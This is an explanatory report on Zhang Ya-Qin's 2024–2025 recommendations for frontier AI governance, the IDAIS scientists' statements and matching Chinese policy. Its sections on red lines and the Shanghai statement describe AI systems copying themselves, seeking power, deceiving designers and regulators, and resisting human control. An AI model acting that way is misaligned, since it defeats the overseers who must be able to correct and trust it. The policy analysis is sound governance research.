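# Zhang Ya-Qin's proposals on frontier AI risk governance, 2024–2025

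## Who Zhang Ya-Qin is and where he made his proposals

Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤, born 1966) is a Chinese-American computer scientist, a former president of the search company Baidu and the founding dean of the Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2024 and 2025 he wrote and spoke about governing the risks of frontier models, the general-purpose AI systems that are among the most capable of their time. He recommended stricter rules for more powerful or riskier systems, labels on AI-generated content, and a person or company legally responsible for every robot and AI agent (a program that plans and carries out tasks with limited human direction). He also wanted more spending on risk research, a few bans, and international coordination.

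In 2024 and 2025, China issued official rules and guidance on several of the subjects Zhang's proposals covered. Whether he had any part in that depends partly on which positions he held and whether he submitted his ideas to the state through a formal channel or only published them.

Zhang entered the University of Science and Technology of China in 1978, at age 12. According to his Tsinghua University faculty page, *张亚勤*, he earned a doctorate in electrical engineering from George Washington University in 1989, spent most of the 1990s in American industrial laboratories, and worked at Microsoft from 1999 to 2014. At Microsoft he helped to set up the Beijing laboratory that became Microsoft Research Asia, led it, and later chaired Microsoft China. He was president of Baidu from 2014 to 2019 and moved to Tsinghua in 2020. His research was mainly in digital video, in which he holds about 60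 American patents.

He has kept close ties to industry. An undated NetEase biography, *重要嘉宾:清华大学张亚勤院士*, describes him as a director of four public companies and chairman of the alliance around Apollo, Baidu's open platform for self-driving cars, with more than 200 partners. Tsinghua AIR also has close ties to industry. Its report on the first half of 2025 describes a joint laboratory with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and a self-driving system for which it had signed up more than ten companies. So Zhang knows the firms that his proposed rules would bind, and he has a stake in some of the technology he forecasts.

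### The CPPCC and how its members make proposals

The obvious formal route for a prominent scientist or executive in China to put forward a policy idea is a proposal to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC). The CPPCC is a national advisory body that works under the leadership of the Communist Party and passes no laws. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, noted in March 2024 that observers sometimes compare it to Britain's House of Lords. The CPPCC meets every March alongside the legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), and the two meetings are together called the Two Sessions. In 2025 the CPPCC sat from 4 to 10 March and the NPC from 5 to 11 March, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's study guide *2025年全国“两会”精神专题学习* (2025).

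According to the CPPCC National Committee's *Introduction to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference* (2024), the committee's members represent 34 sectors, including the political parties, trade unions, science and technology, sport and religion. The Standing Committee decides on admissions through consultation, and people from outside the Communist Party must hold at least 60 percent of the seats in each new committee. Each term lasts five years, and the current committee, the fourteenth, began its term in March 2023.

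The CPPCC Guizhou Provincial Committee's *中国人民政治协商会议贵州省委员会提案工作条例* (2024), which is based on the national rules, sets out how proposals are handled. The proposer submits written opinions and suggestions, and a committee examines them. If the committee accepts the proposal, it opens a file and passes it to the responsible body, which must deal with it and reply in writing but need not adopt it. Proposals may come only from individual members, the parties and people's organisations that take part in the CPPCC, its special committees and sectors, and groups of members at the annual session. Anyone else needs a member or a participating organisation to take up the idea.

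Yang Bing, who heads the office of the national Committee on Proposals, counted more than 5,000 proposals from nearly 2,000 members in a single year. Yu, in *Two Sessions on AI*, a survey of the March 2024 meetings for the newsletter ChinaTalk, noted that the texts of specific proposals are not public and that foreign observers depend on Chinese press coverage. Some local bodies publish more. Chen and Zhao (2021), in *以协商实现治理*, could analyse proposals from 2012 to 2020 because the Shanghai CPPCC had posted a selection on its website, and one Shanghai government office publishes its numbered replies under the heading *建议提案* ("suggestions and proposals"). For national proposals on AI, the usual evidence is a newspaper's summary or the member's own account.

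### The evidence on Zhang's membership

There is no known CPPCC proposal by Zhang, and what evidence exists suggests that he is not a member.

Zhang's honours suggest that he is a foreign national. His own institute, Tsinghua AIR, calls him a foreign member (外籍院士) of the Chinese Academy of Engineering in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), its account of a scientists' meeting in London, and the NetEase biography does too. When the academy elected him in 2021, an AIR newsletter gave the grounds as his contributions to computer science and to exchange and cooperation between China and the United States. He has also received the Chinese Government Friendship Award, which China created in 1991 as its highest honour for foreign experts. Tsinghua AIR listed the award among its news for the first half of 2025.

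The written rules do not make clear whether a foreign national can hold a CPPCC seat. The English text of the CPPCC's *Charter of the Chinese People’s Political Consultative Conference* (2024), which dates from the 2018 revision, requires members to love the motherland, uphold the Party's leadership, keep state secrets and represent their sector, but its articles on membership contain no explicit clause on nationality. The CPPCC amended the charter again in March 2023, as Xinhua's *China releases amended charter of political advisory body* (2023) reported, so the 2018 wording does not establish which rules apply to the present committee.

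Practice seems to be stricter. In 2012 the press reported that the restaurant owner Zhang Lan, a member of the CPPCC committee in Beijing's Chaoyang district, had given up Chinese nationality. An (2012), in *北京政协:张兰仍为委员 没有禁止外籍人士担任*, reports that a district committee official said the charter did not forbid foreign members. But the official added that Zhao Qizheng, then chair of the National Committee's foreign affairs committee, had said during that year's Two Sessions that foreigners may not serve. Zhang Lan kept the seat while the district checked the facts. This is a second-hand report of a spoken remark made more than a decade before the period this report covers. Still, the remark came from a senior figure in the National Committee, and it makes a seat for a foreign academician unlikely.

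Zhang's titles fit this reading. His Tsinghua page lists no CPPCC role, and he signed his main paper of 2024 only as an academician and as dean of AIR. Chinese institutions tend to display CPPCC membership prominently when they can. Tsinghua University's *聚焦2025全国两会* (2025), a news page on that year's Two Sessions, repeatedly puts "member of the National Committee of the CPPCC" before the name of the professor Li Jinghong in its headlines. The next year's page, *聚焦2026全国两会* (2026), does the same for Li, Nie Xin and the economist Bai Chong'en. Zhang appears in neither set of headlines, but these cover only a few days of each session, so his absence is weak evidence by itself. A better comparison is the AI scholar Wang Jian, who, like Zhang, is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. China Daily's *Chinese AI expert urges focus on global impact over AI rivalry* (2026) introduced him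 as both a CPPCC member and an academician of that body.

While Zhang was Baidu's president, his superior, chief executive Li Yanhong (Robin Li), was a member of the previous CPPCC National Committee. Li submitted three proposals on AI in 2019, one of them on AI ethics, according to China Daily's *Tech suggestions and proposals from the 2019 two sessions* (2019). A CPPCC proposal on AI credited to "Baidu" may therefore be Li's rather than Zhang's.

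Zhang was probably not a member of the CPPCC National Committee, but this evidence does not prove it. The committee's own introduction names only its leaders, and only the full membership list for 2023–2028 could settle the question. A member could also have used one of Zhang's ideas in their own proposal, and outsiders could not easily tell because the texts are not public. "Recommendations" is the safer word for what he put forward, and it is also the word he used. The 2024 paper offers five *jianyi* (建议, suggestions or recommendations), whereas the CPPCC's term for a formal proposal is *ti'an* (提案).

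### What documented members proposed on AI risk

Several people who were definitely members raised AI risk at the Two Sessions, though in 2024 they were a minority. According to Yu, most of the AI proposals that year concerned industrial use, computing power, data and talent. Concordia AI's newsletter likewise reported that many were about development, and that those on security mostly focused on information security or cybersecurity.

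Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the internet-security company Qihoo 360, went furthest. Yu reported that Zhou divided the risks of general-purpose AI into three types: technical security (networks, data and the model's output), content security (misuse and malicious applications), and human security (the danger that people could not control a very powerful system). Zhou argued that developers should build safety functions into a model from the start, because adding them afterwards no longer works, and that the state should write standards for evaluating large models. Zhou also wanted government bodies and state-owned enterprises to work with companies that have "AI + security" capabilities, a description that fits Qihoo 360. Yu called this last proposal perhaps self-serving.

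The same doubt applies to Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the cybersecurity company Qi An Xin. Qi warned in 2024 that AI could worsen cyberattacks and military threats and upset the balance between attack and defence. Qi proposed support for joint research, special funds and cheap loans for firms that make "AI + security" products, and training for specialists. Qi raised AI safety again before the 2025 session, prompted by the new Chinese model DeepSeek.

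By then the subject had moved closer to law. Global Times' *Multiple lawmakers, political advisors focus on AI-related topics* (2025) reported on the eve of the session that Li Jinghong, the Tsinghua professor, planned to propose an AI Promotion Law. The law was meant to encourage the technology, and Li wanted it to cover applications, innovation, training, jobs and international cooperation, and to deal with gaps in data supply and copyright. Li counted public distrust, over self-driving taxis for instance, among the obstacles. Enzat Tohti, a member from Xinjiang, submitted a proposal on false content. AI-generated pictures of a buried boy had spread online after an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, and the proposal called for quick legislation, tighter regulation and more responsibility for platforms, according to Global Times' *NPC deputies, CPPCC members call for stronger governance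 on AI deepfakes* (2025). Two businessmen in the NPC pressed the same issue that week. One, Li Dongsheng of the electronics company TCL, asked for compulsory labels on AI-generated material, which Zhang had proposed in writing nine months earlier.

By March 2025 labelling had several advocates, some of them with a formal right to propose it to the state, so an official labelling rule would not by itself show that Zhang had influenced it. CPPCC members receive written replies to their proposals, but the public rarely sees the texts. Zhang published his in full, so anyone can check the wording, but no ministry was obliged to reply.

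### Where Zhang made his recommendations

Zhang made his proposals at conferences, in his institute's publications and through a forum of scientists that he helped to found. The table lists the dated occasions. The 2025 entries come mostly from AIR's half-year report.

| Date | Occasion | Form or subject |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), Oxford | First meeting, with Zhang as co-founder |
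| 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing and Venice | Second and third meetings |
| 24 March 2024 | China Development Forum, Beijing | Speech |
| 6 June 2024 | Paper, AIR | AI trends, self-driving cars, five governance recommendations |
| January 2025 | World Economic Forum, Davos | Talks on international cooperation in AI and on the business of self-driving cars |
| March 2025 | Book, *智能涌现* ("Emergent Intelligence") | AI technology and industry |
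| First half of 2025 | Boao Forum for Asia; China EV100 | Speeches, the second on driverless cars |
| April 2025 | Workshop with the World Economic Forum, Shanghai | Closed-door meeting on self-driving |
| 6 June 2025 | Taihu Dialogue, Wuxi | Panel on AI in science |
| 2025 | IDAIS, Shanghai | Fourth meeting |
| 17–19 April 2026 | IDAIS, London | Fifth meeting, at the Royal Society |

The China Development Forum brings Chinese officials together with business leaders and academics, so policymakers could hear Zhang there. It is separate from the Two Sessions, although in 2024 it followed them by only about two weeks. The 2025 entries are mostly about industry, science and driving. The Davos session on global cooperation comes closest to governance. Zhang appeared there with Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and others, and argued that AI was a product of international cooperation,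 with theory from the West and notable contributions from Chinese scientists and engineers.

The main source for Zhang's recommendations is *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some Views on the Development of AI"), a June 2024 paper that he signed alone (Zhang, 2024). The last of its four main parts covers governance. The others cover the direction of large models, his general views on AI, and self-driving cars, which he expected to spread quickly.

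Zhang founded IDAIS with Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. It brings together leading scientists from China and the West for a few days, usually with governance specialists, to agree on a joint statement. The Safe AI Forum and an AI governance institute at Oxford's Martin School organised the London meeting, where the signatories asked states to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. The dialogues do not bind any government. Their statements carry authority because many well-known people sign them, but having so many signatories also makes it hard to tell which sentences, if any, came from Zhang.

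## What he recommended and how it follows the scientists' joint statements

Zhang's governance recommendations of June 2024 consist of five headings with two or three bullet points each. The joint statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), most of which he signed, go much further into enforcement. He adopted some of the group's ideas and softened others. The rule that every robot must have an owner who is responsible for it seems to be his own, since it has no close counterpart in the group's statements of 2023 and 2024.

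### Why he expects the risks to grow

Zhang worries more about where AI models will be used next than about what they do now. According to Yicai, he described three layers of risk at the China Development Forum in March 2024. The first is in software, where models make mistakes and produce false information. This happens mostly in the virtual world, and he thought the risk was still manageable. The second comes from robots, drones and brain-computer interfaces, which connect the software to physical things and the human body. The third comes when economic, financial and military systems depend on AI.

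By 2025 Zhang was writing more about agents. In an editorial for the journal *科技导报* (Science and Technology Review), he wrote that the length of tasks AI can handle was doubling every seven months. He expected that as agents with their own goals spread, behaviour would become hard to predict and chain reactions would occur, especially in scientific research and critical infrastructure. He also raised the risk rating for malicious use in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields from "low" to "medium", but did not say whose scale he was using.

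He expected robots and biological AI to take longer. In a November 2025 speech, transcribed by the Center for China and Globalization (2025), he guessed that humanoid robots would need about ten years to pass a Turing test (to perform so well that people cannot tell them from a human). For AI linked to the brain, he guessed 15 to 20 years. He called for "specific and very prompt measures" against the risks but, unlike the 2024 paper, named none.

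### Tiers for large models

Zhang's first recommendation is to sort large models into classes and grades, with limits on use and an evaluation system for frontier models. The limits depend on the setting, and Zhang gives medicine and self-driving as examples of high-risk settings that need strict safety standards. The evaluation would cover safety, reliability and performance, including accuracy, response speed, use of resources and protection of privacy.

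He does not say how many tiers there should be, what would put a model in a higher one, who would run the tests or what would happen to a model that failed. It is also unclear who would be responsible for complying. A limit on use would most naturally apply to the hospital or carmaker that deploys a model, and an evaluation to the company that trained it. Several items on his list measure product quality more than danger, since a fast, accurate and cheap model could still help someone build a weapon.

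The first IDAIS statement, which Zhang had signed the previous October, was clearer about who must act. Its signatories wanted governments to require registration of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies, and independent audits of frontier developers (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). Developers would also have to share their risk assessments with the authorities. The signatories did not set the threshold either.

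Setting one is hard. According to the organisers' brief, Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, said on a panel with Zhang in March 2024 that companies do not know what regulators care about most, while regulators do not know what risks the technology carries.

All of this concerns models. Zhang deals with agents and robots under a separate heading, and he did not propose tiers for agents in his 2025 editorial, his November speech, or any other known statement from that year. Grading agents by risk would fit his reasoning, but it would go beyond what he is known to have proposed.

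### Labels and entity mapping

Zhang's second recommendation, which he calls "ID entity mapping", has two parts. The first is to label AI-generated content and digital humans (computer-generated presenters or personas), as advertisements are labelled, so that users can tell what they are looking at. The second covers what Zhang calls physical and biological subordinate agents. Under his proposal, a subordinate such as a robot must be mapped to a principal (a person, a company or another legal entity) so that others can trace responsibility to that principal if the robot causes trouble.

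His wording leaves some doubt about whether principals are responsible for software agents as well as robots. The bullet on labels covers "digital humans and other agents", but the bullet on responsibility mentions only robots. Since both fall under a heading that calls for tracing the responsible party, it is reasonable to extend the duty to software agents, though Zhang does not spell this out. He also leaves open who would issue the IDs and keep the register, whether the principal is the maker, the owner or the user, and whether a principal must pay for all the harm its robot does or only for harm it could have prevented.

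### Ten percent or one third

Zhang's third recommendation is to set aside money for research on AI risk. In March 2024 he asked AI developers to spend 10 percent of their funds on it, according to Yicai. By June he was saying that companies, national foundations and research institutions should all put at least 10 percent of their investment in large models into risk research. For Zhang, this includes both policy research and technical work, such as designing models whose decisions people can explain.

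Zhang had already put his name to three documents that asked for more than three times that share. In October 2023 the IDAIS signatories called on leading developers to commit at least one third of their AI research and development (R&D) spending to safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion. In the Center for Human-Compatible AI release, Zhang himself called it "crucial" for governments and companies to invest heavily, but he gave no figure. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, published the same month with Zhang and three Turing Award winners among its co-authors, also asked companies and governments for at least a third (Insurance Journal, 2023). The Beijing meeting's statement repeated the demand two weeks before the speech in which Zhang proposed 10 percent.

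Zhang has not explained the gap. He may have thought companies would accept a tenth more easily, and "at least 10 percent" does not contradict a third. But the two shares also have different bases, which could matter more than the percentages. Suppose a company spends 1 billion yuan a year on AI R&D, including 600 million on large models. The IDAIS rule would require it to spend about 333 million on safety. Zhang's would require 60 million if "investment" means R&D on large models. If it also includes another 2.4 billion for chips and data centres, his rule would require 10 percent of 3 billion, or 300 million, nearly as much as the IDAIS rule. In his paper, he does not specify which he means or name anyone to check the accounts. A company could also count work on explainable models that it would have done anyway to improve its product.

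### Red lines, and where his list stops

For the fourth recommendation Zhang borrowed. His two red lines are almost a translation of the first two in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of the Beijing meeting that March. An AI system must not be able to copy or upgrade itself unless people have explicitly approved and helped, and this includes building new systems of similar or greater ability. And no AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence. After these, Zhang's list ends in an ellipsis. The Beijing list has three more:

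- **Weapons.** No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely, or able, to cross the other lines.

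The ellipsis is probably just an abbreviation, since Zhang kept the order of the original and had signed the full list three months earlier. Still, a reader who has only his paper misses the line on deception, which is important because test results from a model that can fool its testers are poor evidence of whether it would cross the other lines.

The two lines he kept also restrict different things. The ban on self-copying covers a capability, which developers can try to test for before release, while the ban on power-seeking covers behavior. Neither Zhang nor the Beijing signatories say how much influence is undue. The ban on self-improvement is in tension with Zhang's prediction, in the same paper, that agents will reach a high degree of self-iteration and upgrading. The ban and the prediction are compatible if a person approves each step, but he does not say whether that means approving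 every new version or giving one general permission at the start.

Zhang's paper does not say how to enforce the red lines. In Beijing, the scientists had proposed enforcing them by requiring developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, and by denying countries access to global markets unless an international audit found that their rules met a common standard.

The fifth recommendation, international coordination, is milder. Zhang proposes joint laboratories, common technical standards and a coordination mechanism, particularly for data privacy and security. He does not say who would run the mechanism or what would happen to a country that stays out.

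### An illustration: an agent buys dangerous chargers

An invented case shows what the five recommendations would do in practice. A small shop gives an AI agent access to its payment account and asks it to restock phone chargers as cheaply as possible. A start-up built the agent on a larger developer's model. The agent finds an unknown seller abroad, ignores signs that the chargers are counterfeit and orders 500. One charger overheats and burns a customer.

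| Recommendation | Before the purchase | After the injury |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers for models | The developer's model goes through an evaluation. Limits on use apply only if regulators treat online buying as high-risk | The test results can serve as evidence. Zhang sets no penalty and no duty to retest |
| Labels and mapping | The seller can see that the buyer is an AI agent. A record ties the agent to the shop or the start-up | The customer can find the party on record |
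| 10 percent for risk research | The developer pays for research into failures of this kind | Investigators may be better able to explain the agent's choice |
| Red lines | No effect: buying chargers is neither self-copying nor power-seeking | No effect |
| International coordination | Both countries recognise the same IDs and product standards | Authorities exchange records on the seller |

Mapping matters most here. It works well if one honest company runs the agent and has registered it, but small changes to that scenario make it fail.

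First, if the shop runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, no developer controls the copy, and a dishonest user can remove its ID. A payment company could still refuse orders from unregistered agents, but the check would then depend on the payment company instead of the model. This case matters because Zhang expects about 80 percent of models to be open, according to the Center for China and Globalization's transcript of his November speech.

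The shop's agent might also start a second agent to compare prices, which starts a third on another company's server, and the third places the order. A register would need a rule that each new agent inherits the principal of the agent that made it, and Zhang doesn't propose one. In the same speech he predicted an "internet of agents" in which everyone's agents work together. A bad purchase could then result from an exchange between agents with several principals.

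Even the original story has three candidates: the shop, the start-up and the model developer. The law firm Clifford Chance describes the same difficulty in *エージェンティックAIの責任は誰が負うのか* (2025), a Japanese briefing on responsibility for AI agents. The firm writes that it is unclear whether the "master" of an AI system is the company that made it, the person who programmed it or the user who gave the instruction.

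### The case for and against holding an owner liable

The best argument for Zhang's rule is that it gives an injured person someone to seek compensation from, and gives that party a reason to be careful. A shop that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes will cap the agent's spending and restrict it to approved sellers. Kolt (2026) applies the law of agency to AI agents and argues that governing them needs new technical and legal infrastructure to support inclusivity, visibility and liability. Entity mapping would supply some of the visibility and a starting point for liability.

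Zhang's rule that a robot can never be ultimately responsible would also exclude the less attractive solution of treating the AI itself as a legal entity. Clifford Chance reports in *Who is responsible for agentic AI* that some people want this because responsibility becomes harder to pin on a person the further their decision is from the result. But a software agent with no money of its own cannot compensate anyone.

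A business can be responsible for an agent it cannot control. Kolt warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work well on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. The shopkeeper in the example cannot check thousands of price comparisons an hour. If the law makes the shop pay regardless of fault, the party that understands the system least bears the cost. If the shop pays only when it was careless, it can argue that it could not have foreseen the mistake, and the customer may get nothing. In the 2023 paper that Insurance Journal covered, Zhang and his co-authors instead wanted governments to make companies legally liable for harms from their own frontier systems that the companies could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

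Existing law gives only partial answers. Under a US statute on electronic transactions, an automated agent can bind a person to a contract if its action is "legally attributable" to that person. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, notes that courts have room to decide when an action meets that test. The statute might settle whether the shop must pay the seller, but it does not settle who compensates the customer.

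Legal scholars disagree about how much new law AI agents need. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises an argument by Herbosch that courts could treat bad training data as a manufacturing defect and handle causation much as they do in medical malpractice. In the same survey, Deven Desai and Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology prefer solutions from computer science to new rules modelled on human agents. Dunlop, Pan and colleagues, in *Position*, suggest asking which properties of an agent make which harms foreseeable, rather than when a system counts as an agent.

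Mapping would help under any of these approaches, because a court needs to know who ran the agent before it can decide who was at fault. But it doesn't fully settle who pays. One way to complete the rule would be to make the operator liable to the victim first, with a right to recover the money from the developer if the model was defective. Zhang's 2024 paper does not propose this or any other order of liability.

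### From Venice to London

The later IDAIS statements fill some of the gaps in Zhang's paper. At Venice in September 2024, the participants worked on how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Their agreed text, which Nathan Gardels reproduces in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, contains something close to a working system of tiers. Scientists and governments would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be near a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. Developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned demonstration that the design keeps the probability of harm low, and states could require independent experts to approve it before further training or release. Monitoring would continue after release.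 The scientists also wanted an international body to bring together national safety authorities, and global research funds that would eventually equal a third of AI R&D.

It is unclear whether Zhang signed the Venice statement. He took part in the meeting, but in a copy of the signatory lists from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, he is missing from the Venice list, though he appears on those for Oxford, Beijing and Shanghai. The omission could be a clerical error. Until the original list is checked, the Venice statement is better evidence of the group's position than of his.

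Futurism complained that the Venice statement covered countermeasures at length but was vague about the risks. The Shanghai statement of July 2025, which Zhang signed, is more specific and addresses deception, the last of the red lines missing from his 2024 paper. The signatories wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier IDAIS statements had described such risks largely as future ones.

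At Shanghai, the scientists asked developers for safety assurance, including monitoring before and after release. They also called for red lines that countries can verify, with an international body to coordinate them, and for research on systems that are safe by design. Zhang's 2025 editorial fits this shift. He listed deception, escape from constraints and resistance to human supervision among the growing dangers, and was more pessimistic about international cooperation, which he thought was weakening under geopolitical pressure.

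In London in April 2026, the scientists' focus shifted from AI escaping control to people misusing it. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that Zhang signed this statement too. In the full text, on the Tsinghua AIR website, the signatories forecast that, on current trends, people outside government with very few resources will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They considered some damage already likely. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly, and said that in two years frontier systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them on laboratory troubleshooting and similar tasks.

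The remedies are also more concrete than anything in Zhang's 2024 paper. Governments and developers would agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and would write them into a legal compact rather than rely on voluntary promises alone. Defenders would get early access to new models so they could fix weaknesses first. For biology, the signatories asked for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids. They also proposed tiers of oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, so that developers would not make the most serious judgements alone. These tiers would depend on what an AI system can do, whereas Zhang's paper gives no criterion for its tiers and ties its limits to the setting. Neither text has a separate scale for agents.

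Zhang wanted to tie each robot to an owner so that others could trace responsibility after something went wrong. The London signatories also rely on identity, but they want developers to check who the user is before giving access to the most dangerous capabilities. This addresses the malicious buyer whom a register would miss, but only while the developer controls access. For open-weight models, whose release nobody can reverse, the signatories suggest delaying release where necessary and filtering dangerous biological material out of the training data, which they describe as a way to slow the spread, not a lasting solution.

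The London text does not set a share of R&D for safety, either the tenth Zhang proposed or the third proposed earlier. Loss of control, the danger behind the two red lines he published in 2024, appears in the text only as one of the broader future risks.

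## How far Chinese policy matches his recommendations

Chinese policy comes closest to Zhang's proposals on labels and tiers, but the state had started work on both before he published his paper in June 2024. Officials have recognised the dangers that his red lines address but have not adopted the red lines as bans. No known official text contains anything like his proposed 10 percent for risk research, or a general duty to name an owner for every robot and agent. No known source credits him with any of these policies.

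| Zhang's recommendation | Closest official text | How close | Earlier official text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers for models | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024–2026 | Close and more specific, but not binding | Generative AI rules, 2023 |
| Labels | Labelling Measures, 2025 | Close and binding | Deep-synthesis rules, 2023 |
| An owner for every robot and agent | Agent guidelines and Framework 3.0, 2026 | Weak: they cover identity and unclear responsibility | None known |
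| 10 percent for risk research | Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | More investment, but no figure | None known |
| Red lines on self-copying and power-seeking | Framework, from 2024 | Listed as risks, not banned | Ethical norms on human control, 2021 |
| International coordination | Action Plan, 2025 | Close in general terms | Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 |

### Labels

China's rules on "deep synthesis" (using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video) took effect in January 2023. They require conspicuous labels on synthetic content (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

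The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft of more detailed labelling Measures in September 2024. It released the final version on 14 March 2025 with a compulsory technical standard, and both took effect on 1 September. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the Measures implement requirements already in the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI.

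The Measures bind both the services that generate content and the platforms that distribute it. Generating services must add two kinds of label. An explicit label is one that people can see or hear, such as a line of text in a chatbot's answer, and is required where the content could mislead the public. An implicit label is stored in the file's metadata and includes the provider's name and a content ID.

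When someone posts an AI-generated picture, the platform must mark it as AI-generated if it finds the implicit label. If that label is missing but a user reports that AI made the picture, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is no report either, but a visible label or other evidence of generation remains, the platform marks it as suspected AI-generated content. Someone who removes both labels and leaves no other evidence can still avoid all three marks.

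Explicit labels do what Zhang asked for. Implicit labels also provide a small part of the entity mapping he proposed, because they link a file to the company whose service generated it. But they don't identify the person who requested the file, and they don't apply to agents that buy goods or move money.

The CAC's draft appeared three months after Zhang's paper. That would have been a short time to pick up his idea and write a regulation, and the CAC already had a labelling duty to build on. The case of Li Dongsheng, the TCL chairman and legislator, shows how dates can mislead. Li called for compulsory labels around the opening of the March 2025 session, and the CAC released the final Measures three days after it closed. But the draft had already been public for six months, so Li could at most have sped up or strengthened the final version.

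### Tiers for models

Article 3 of China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires "classified and graded" supervision but sets no grades. Zhang also wrote about classes and grades, so the state may have influenced him on this point.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, written by TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, gives more detail. None of its three versions is binding. Version 1.0 (2024) recommends grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses. It also recommends registering systems that pass a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity or that serve particular industries. Zhang's paper has no registration threshold, though the IDAIS statement he signed at Oxford includes one.

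Version 2.0, of September 2025, has a clearer method. It grades risk by how intelligent a system is, what it is used for and the scale of that use, according to Sheehan and Singer in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). For example, the same model would pose a greater risk if it directed ambulances across a province than if it wrote advertisements for one shop. Zhang's paper roughly matches two of the three factors, since his limits depend on the setting and his evaluation applies to the most capable models, but he did not mention scale.

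TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three factors and matches countermeasures to the grade. It is still only guidance, but in a China Daily interview (*Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a benchmark that regulators may use when supervising companies.

The grades, now only guidance, could become binding. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such documents into binding standards much faster than the United States does, and they point out that it has already done so with labelling. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard. In April 2026 the committee listed grading AI applications among its priorities for the year, according to AI Safety in China.

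An evaluation system for frontier models was also a central part of Zhang's first recommendation. China has required providers to assess generative AI since 2023, but Singer and colleagues write that these assessments focus mainly on politically sensitive content. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a researcher at one of the institutes that worked on version 3.0 describes the broader system its drafters have in mind, which combines self-assessment by companies, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, published more than two years after Zhang's paper, a CAC official acknowledges that China still lacks regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data, find backdoors in open-source components and check models' safeguards.

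### Agents and their owners

Officials have gone further than Zhang on agents in one respect, since he proposed no tiers for them. The CAC, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on agents on 8 May 2026 (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). The three bodies want a "classified and tiered framework" for agents, along with testing and certification (Science and Technology Daily, *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents*, 2026). They also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, according to a translation by the newsletter Sinocism. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, considers the guidelines China's first systematic treatment of agents as a subject of governance in their own right.

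A month later, the state news site Xinhuanet and a research academy under the industry ministry published a guide that sorts AI assistants into five grades by how well protected they are, not how dangerous they are. Assistants in the lowest grade meet basic compliance requirements, and those in the highest can resist sophisticated, persistent attacks. Buyers are supposed to choose a grade that suits the risk of their setting. In financial services, the guide requires a person to review any operation involving funds. That rule might have stopped the charger purchase in the earlier example if it had covered shops. This is an industry guide, not law, and its compilers have interests of their own. Xinhuanet's report on the guide recommends Xinhua's news archive as a trusted source of knowledge for assistants.

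None of this amounts to entity mapping, Zhang's proposal to record who is responsible for each agent. In Framework 3.0, TC260 treats an agent's identity mainly as a security problem, listing stolen credentials, impersonation and excessive permissions. A credential lets a computer system decide what an agent may do, but an agent can hold a valid one without any public record of its owner.

The committee comes closer to Zhang's position on robots. It warns that if responsibility for AI with a physical body is unclear, people could have no basis for holding anyone accountable after an accident. Zhang wanted his rule to solve this problem, but the Framework is not binding and does not require an owner to be registered. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, proposes exploring traceability for AI services but does not require registration either. No known Chinese rule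 requires every agent or robot to have a registered principal.

### Red lines, money and coordination

The wording is most similar on the red lines. In version 1.0 of the Framework, published six months after the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, TC260 listed the danger that future AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself and seek power over humans. Zhang wanted such behaviors banned, while the committee only included them in a long list of risks.

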